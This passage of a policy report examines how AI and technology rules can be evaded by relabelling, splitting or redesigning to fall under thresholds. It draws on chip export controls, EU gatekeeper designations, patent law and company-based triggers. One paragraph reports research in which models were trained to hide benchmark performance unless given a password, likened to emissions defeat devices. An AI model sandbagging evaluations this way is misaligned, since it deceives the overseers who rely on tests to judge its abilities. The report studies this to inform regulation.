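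China has its own controls on these chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first H200 deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import licences, and that buyers had to keep most of their permitted chips outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite its American approvals. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions.

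Licensing gives a manufacturer less reason to redesign a chip to fall just under a threshold, because officials also consider the buyer. However, a Chinese company could use a chip without importing it by renting computing power from a data centre in another country, which would be the legal buyer. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, provides such access, and American authorities are investigating whether it diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China.

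The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on 15 November whose stated aim is to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through remote computing in third countries. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

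### How long each gap stayed open

| Gap | How long it lasted | What closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Safari and the App Store as separate services | It never opened; the Commission decided about nine weeks after Apple's notification | The Commission's comparison of the services' purposes |
| iPadOS below 45 million end users | Duties began nearly eight months later than for the iPhone's system | Designation after an investigation |
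| A800 and H800 | About 13 months from the first rule to the second | A rule that measured different properties |
| H20 | About 17 months from the second rule to the export halt | A halt that the government reversed after three months |
| Remote access to chips | About four years from the first rule | A rule aimed at remote access |

Apple had to notify the Commission, and its duties followed from the Commission's decision. Officials therefore examined its argument about the number of browsers before the rules applied and before Apple could benefit from it. Nvidia, by contrast, could measure its own chip, conclude that it was below the limit and begin selling. The American government then had to write a new rule while sales continued.

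Delay also did more lasting damage to the chip controls than to the Commission's rules for Apple. Once the Commission designated iPadOS, Apple had six months to comply, after which iPad users and developers could benefit from the duties. Chinese customers could keep using the A800s and H800s they had bought before November 2023, so the new rule could only limit further sales.

The Commission's method lets it respond faster but gives companies less certainty. Apple followed the annex's instruction to separate services by purpose, and the Commission agreed with it about operating systems but not about browsers or stores. Nvidia, by contrast, had an exact figure to design for until officials changed the rule. The Commission's method also requires staff who can study each service in detail. That is manageable under the Digital Markets Act, where the Commission supervised only seven gatekeepers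 and 23 services at the end of 2025, but it would be much harder for the thousands of companies that may sell high-risk AI systems.

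## Which definitional designs resist recharacterisation

Software patents provide a long record of people changing a description to change a legal result. But patent applicants and AI companies have different goals, and different people check their descriptions, so only some of the lessons apply to AI regulation.

### The limits of the patent comparison

A patent applicant wants its claim to fall inside a legal category, while an AI company usually wants its system to stay outside one. This difference matters most in doubtful cases. An applicant unsure whether a claim qualifies must persuade an examiner before getting a patent, but a vendor unsure whether its CV-ranking tool is high-risk can decide that it isn't and start selling.

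A patent applicant who rewords a claim to make it narrower gives up part of the monopoly, but an AI vendor that renames a suitability score a "relevance score" still sells the same tool to the same supermarkets.

Legislators can, however, make a label more expensive to use. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers who each pay €2,000 a year, and 300 of them bought the tool only because its advertising mentioned hiring. If a line in the terms of service is enough to exclude hiring, the vendor loses nothing. If the vendor must also remove hiring from its advertising, as the European Commission's draft guidelines would require, it loses €600,000 a year, more than the €400,000 that compliance with the EU AI Act might cost.

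Patent drafting and AI regulation differ most in who checks the description. An examiner reads every patent application, whereas most AI companies classify their own systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States under President Biden's order and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of verifying them. Patent examination also leaves a public record of the wording an applicant tried and abandoned, and American courts can stop the patent's owner from reclaiming what the applicant gave up. An AI company can draft several descriptions in private and publish only one that falls outside the regulatory definition.

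When American courts let the form of a patent claim decide the result, attorneys learned to use the right form, even when that meant giving up part of the patent monopoly. AI companies have more reason to do the same, because they give up nothing by rewording the descriptions of their systems.

*COMVIK* and *Alice* suggest that officials should disregard features anyone can add and pay less attention to vocabulary. That should hold for AI too, but only where an official applies the test. The statistics on rejected patents are the least applicable to AI. Attorneys adjusted to *Alice* partly because examiners kept telling them which claims had failed. A company that classifies its own systems gets no such feedback, so the patent figures can't predict how many AI companies will reword their documents.

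### Rules, standards and creative compliance

A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, settles in advance what the law requires, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a court to settle it afterwards. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the choice depends largely on how often the law will apply, because a rule takes more work to write but less work to apply in each case.

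Suppose a rule costs €2 million to write and €1,000 to apply to each system, while a standard costs €200,000 to write and €20,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper above

(2,000,000 − 200,000) / (20,000 − 1,000) ≈ 95 systems.

On these figures, officials should judge a few dozen frontier models individually and write firm rules for thousands of hiring tools. The EU AI Act does nearly the reverse. It starts with an exact numerical threshold for models, but exempts some hiring tools if they do not "materially influence" a decision, which requires case-by-case judgment.

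This calculation doesn't account for people who change their behaviour to suit the rule. David Weisbach, a tax scholar, addressed this problem in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A tax rule can treat a rare transaction wrongly without much harm as long as the transaction stays rare. But taxpayers choose their transactions, so it becomes common once advisers notice the mistake. Nvidia's A800 fits this pattern, because there was little reason to make a fast chip with slower connections until the export rule exempted such chips.

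Weisbach's remedy is an anti-abuse rule, which lets officials disregard an arrangement that satisfies the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. He argued that such a rule can simplify tax law, because legislators no longer need a detailed provision for every rare transaction.

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied how companies and their advisers respond to financial regulation, were less confident that broad standards solve the problem. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), they described "creative compliance", which means complying with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Detailed rules make this easy, but broad standards tend to become detailed rules, because companies press for guidance and then treat it as the new letter of the law.

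New York City's hiring law became more rigid in this way when the city's department defined "substantially assist" by three conditions, one of which concerns the weights on an employer's form.

### Nine designs compared

The table rates how well nine kinds of definition resist the three forms of recharacterisation. The ratings assume that an official eventually examines the case. They are judgements, most based on a single episode or worked example.

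| Design | Relabelling | Splitting | Redesign to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Good: a new name alone would not have changed the A100's transfer rate | Poor: a browser with 50 million users can become two with 40 and 10 million | Poor: the A800 and Japan's heavier cars |
| Number with counting rules | Good in California, which counts reinforcement learning whatever its purpose; fair in the EU, where purpose matters | Fair: the EU adds up one provider's training, but two unrelated companies can train a model in turn | Poor: a distilled student can stay below the threshold |
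| Capability test | Fair: "not a frontier model" was defensible for GPT-4.1 under some definitions only | Fair: a developer can submit a bare model for testing and sell it with tools | Fair: removing a dangerous ability serves the law, but a developer can worsen a perplexity score at almost no cost |
| Stated purpose | Poor: the lift camera that only "shortens waiting times" | Fair: the Commission would assess one vendor's three CV modules together | Poor: a hiring tool rebuilt as a general assistant can still rank CVs |
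| Foreseeable use | Good: terms of service do not excuse an unsafe image generator | Fair: the vendor of one CV module may not foresee what customers connect to it | Good: an image generator escapes the ban by adding real safeguards |
| Two-stage test | Good: calling auction conditions "rules" did not help Hitachi | Fair: the charging-station claim looked more technical without its billing step | Good: generic hardware did not save Alice's claims |
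| Official designation | Good: the Commission rejected Apple's account of what iMessage was | Good: Safari remained one browser | Good but slow: the Commission designated iPadOS although it was below the user threshold |
| Anti-circumvention clause | Fair: the EU fine for misclassifying a system requires evidence of motive | Probably good: Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids it, but no court has applied it to a deliberate split | Doubtful: Nvidia could reply that it had met a "clear test" |
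| Company-based trigger | Good: OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 would not have mattered | Fair: affiliates can count together, but independent partners do not | Good for large companies, which stay covered when their models need less compute; poor for small ones |

A numerical threshold is less objective than it looks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that training compute has no agreed standard of measurement, and that most estimates include only the final pre-training run. Yew and colleagues add that spreading training across many separate devices makes total compute hard to measure, which gives a developer a plausible excuse for not knowing that it crossed a threshold.

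An early draft of California's SB 1047, from May 2024, was worded to make its compute threshold harder to avoid through redesign. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered models trained with enough compute to be reasonably expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A clause like this might well cover a leading 2026 model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. But at the end of 2024 Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10²⁶, so a developer would have had to compare its model with a hypothetical one. Legislators dropped the wording from the final bill.

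Capability tests have a similar weakness when the developer controls the model under test. Yew and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude models so that a password determined how well they did on a benchmark. An evaluator who doesn't know the password would underestimate what the model could do for customers. Yew and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions only during official tests.

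In AI law, a two-stage test could use compute as a first filter, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends, and then examine what each remaining model can do. Nearly every software claim can meet the hardware requirement in European patent law, but a compute filter can exclude a dangerous model before anyone examines it. Officials would therefore need the power to add models that the filter missed.

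### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that frontier rules apply to large AI developers, whatever models they are building. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on AI research and development intended to produce models with broad abilities comparable to those of people. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could base the threshold on compute spending instead.

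They compare AI developers with banks. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make the drug riskier, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI developer similarly creates risks that do not come from any one model, for example if it fails to protect a secret training method or to screen employees who might sabotage its systems.

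Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument concerns how hard it is to define a model's compute. Legislators must decide whether to count a training run twice if it fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training. They must also decide whether a small model falls under the law because its design came from a larger, regulated model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit such questions to stay just below a threshold.

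They also think capability triggers give a developer a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new duties. A company-based trigger removes that reason, at least for coverage, because the developer has the duties whatever its tests find. It also means no one has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The law could require the company to report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of its models.

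Ball made a related point about incentives in an earlier essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Developers already want to reduce their compute costs, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. Escaping a size threshold means staying small, but companies generally want to grow.

California and New York already consider company size, but only in addition to compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reports that legislators raised California's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's RAISE Act originally set compute-spending thresholds of $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million in total. The amended act uses California's revenue test.

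The following table applies three triggers to four imaginary companies.

| Company | Revenue | AI research spending | Largest training run | SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million alone | Research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | $20 billion | $8 billion | 8 × 10²⁵ | No duties | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | $50 million | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Lighter duties | Not covered | Covered |
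| Small, efficient laboratory | $20 million | $100 million | 5 × 10²⁵ | No duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Supermarket chain | $30 billion | $50 million | None | No duties | Covered | Not covered |

SB 53 misses the established developer because it covers only companies that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. The 2022 export rule had the same flaw, which let Nvidia's A800 escape it. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that legislators could make either of two conditions sufficient. Under that design, SB 53 would cover the established developer, but also the supermarket chain.

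Revenue alone is a poor measure of AI activity. *More on SB 53*, a critical post on the newsletter Out of Control, cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. It also objects that a powerful model is no safer when a start-up with little revenue trains it. Research spending works better for both retailers and start-ups. It also avoids a delay in SB 53, which uses the previous year's revenue. A start-up whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028.

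### Escaping a company-based trigger

A company that spends $1.8 billion a year on AI research could split into two that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect any such split to be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier.

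SB 53 addresses the problem by counting affiliates' revenue together with the developer's. It defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, even through intermediaries. Splitting a developer into subsidiaries would therefore not reduce the revenue counted. But if a company with many small shareholders gave each of them shares in a new, separate company, the two might have no common controller and so not be affiliates. A large investor that supplied a start-up with money and computers but did not control it would not be an affiliate either.

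The affiliate rule also applies to revenue and not, on its face, to compute. Two subsidiaries might therefore train a model in turn and each stay below the compute threshold, as two unrelated companies could. A reader of *More on SB 53* suggested that the act's counting rule might prevent this, because it includes "the original training run" when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. If courts read the rule that way, the second subsidiary would be above the threshold, but so might an unrelated company that made only a small change to someone else's model.

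Splitting a real business is expensive, because the two halves can no longer share staff, chips and research. Few companies would do it to avoid SB 53, which mostly requires them to publish documents and report incidents, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. A licensing regime that could delay a profitable model by months would give them a much stronger reason to split.

A developer could still relabel its spending in its accounts. Suppose it spends $1.15 billion, including $200 million on adapting a general model for programmers. If it records the $200 million as product engineering, its reported research spending falls to $950 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording limits this by counting work with either an express or a "foreseeable" aim of producing general abilities. Research tax credits may also help, because a company that claims them has a reason to report high research spending.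 However, the tax definition of research differs from Ball and Ramakrishnan's, so the two figures need not match.

Large companies can also leave the development to someone else. *More on SB 53* expects most of them to license a model from another company and customise it, which, on the post's reading, keeps them outside California's definition. This does little harm if the original developer is subject to the full duties, but a large buyer could commission a model from a start-up whose revenue is too low for those duties to apply.

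The small, efficient laboratory is a more serious problem because it can fall outside the definition without trying to. Bommasani and colleagues argue against general measures of company size for this reason, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also fairly small by measures such as the number of employees. Their objection applies less to research spending, which at least measures AI activity, but any spending threshold will miss a company that builds something dangerous cheaply.

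Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but reply that the largest developers will still create distinctive risks because new abilities will tend to appear in their models first. They add that a second set of company rules might work if only a few smaller firms had a particular dangerous ability. If such abilities spread widely, they see strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models as a threat to personal liberty, and would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. They concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

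Given that concession, a company-based trigger is best suited to duties about how a large developer runs its business, such as security and internal testing. A rule meant to keep models with a particular dangerous ability from becoming available has to cover small developers too, so it needs some criterion based on the model itself.

### What resistant definitions cost

A test that is hard to draft around can also hurt people it was not aimed at. The *Alice* test left applicants with real inventions unsure whether their claims would pass. The Patent Office's later guidance made examiners' decisions more predictable but did not bind the courts.

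Similarly, a vendor might copy an example of an exempt CV tool from the Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI and still lose in court.

Broad wording can also cover conduct that nobody meant to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It covered AI decisions that materially affected access to jobs and services, and it also counted the small choices leading up to those decisions. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment and a risk management plan, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. Splitting a decision into steps would have been a hard way to avoid the bill only because the bill covered nearly every step.

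Official designation avoids some of this overbreadth by letting an authority choose its cases, but companies then depend on the authority's judgement. Nvidia was in this position when the American government halted exports of its H20 chip and then allowed them again. California legislators removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust which developers SB 53 covers.

A federal agency with such a power would also face two legal limits, which LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and they now expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. An agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of model could lose on either ground.

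Judging cases individually is also slow. The delay of nearly eight months in designating iPadOS mattered little because the iPad was still on sale. A developer may replace an AI model within eight months, so a designation that names one model could arrive after most customers have stopped using it. Designating the company, or the model and its successors, would reduce this problem.

These costs fall hardest on small companies. The few frontier developers can pay lawyers to argue with the Commission for months, but a vendor with 20 employees and one hiring tool may withdraw the tool if it can't work out whether the law applies. Flexible standards therefore seem better suited to frontier models than to hiring software. For hiring software, a longer list of binding examples might do more good, even though some vendors would design their tools around it.

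### Burdens of proof and public registers

Legislators can strengthen a definition without rewriting it by changing who must prove what. A developer above the EU compute threshold must persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can decide for itself that the hiring law doesn't cover its tool and publish nothing.

The difference matters because investigations are rare. Suppose high-risk compliance costs a vendor €400,000, and the vendor has a 1% chance of an investigation if it wrongly excludes itself. A fine would have to reach

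€400,000 / 0.01 = €40 million

to make the two choices equally expensive, which is above the highest fixed amount in the AI Act, €35 million. If the chance of an investigation were 10%, a fine of €4 million would be enough. (Some vendors would comply anyway, and bad publicity adds to the cost of being caught.)

A presumption works best when it depends on something an outsider can check, such as how closely a hiring score matches the outcome, as in Colorado's draft rules. But honest companies must also collect evidence to rebut the presumption.

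Public registers help regulators decide whom to investigate. In July 2026, the EU dropped the summary of reasons for each exemption from its register of exempted systems. If it restored the summary, competitors and rejected applicants could compare a vendor's reasons with its advertising. The register also leaves out vendors that say their general assistants were never intended for hiring. Registering every such product would be excessive, but the EU could require registration for assistants with many business customers.

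A register of models could require developers to report every training run that used more than half the threshold amount of compute. Officials could then check whether runs clustered just below the threshold, as the weights of Japanese cars clustered just above each step in the fuel-economy standard. Developers would object that the figures reveal business secrets, so officials might have to publish them in ranges.

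Self-reported entries still need checking. Yew and colleagues recommend independent risk assessments, but note that the AI Act limits outside assessment for now because certifiers have too little experience.

### Advance rulings and revision dates

An advance ruling gives a company an official answer before it acts. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, issues private letter rulings, which apply the law to facts a taxpayer has described. These rulings generally protect only that taxpayer, and only if the description was accurate.

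An AI authority could do the same for a vendor that is unsure whether sorting CVs by keyword makes its tool high-risk. The vendor would submit its instructions, advertising and a working copy, and the ruling would lapse if any of them changed in a relevant way. This would give AI companies an examiner like the one patent applicants already have, but only if they asked for one, and companies with weak cases probably would not. Published rulings would also show other vendors where the boundary lies, which would help both those trying to comply and those trying to avoid the definition.

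Numbers need revision because technology changes what they measure. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimated that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using

- about 4 × 10²⁵ operations after one year;
- about 6 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, or four doublings.

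A legislator who wants to keep covering the same abilities would therefore have to lower the threshold, while one who wants to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise it as developers use more compute. A revision date doesn't help much unless the statute also states which of these goals the threshold is meant to serve. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a threshold to fit the purpose of the rule.

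The power to revise the threshold matters as much as the date. The European Commission has that power, but California's Department of Technology does not. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, but whether this covers the threshold will depend on the statute's wording.

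The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that separate revisions could make legal definitions of frontier models diverge. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies. A single definition would prevent a developer from counting as a frontier developer in one state but not another. However, a developer who found a way around that definition would avoid it in every state.
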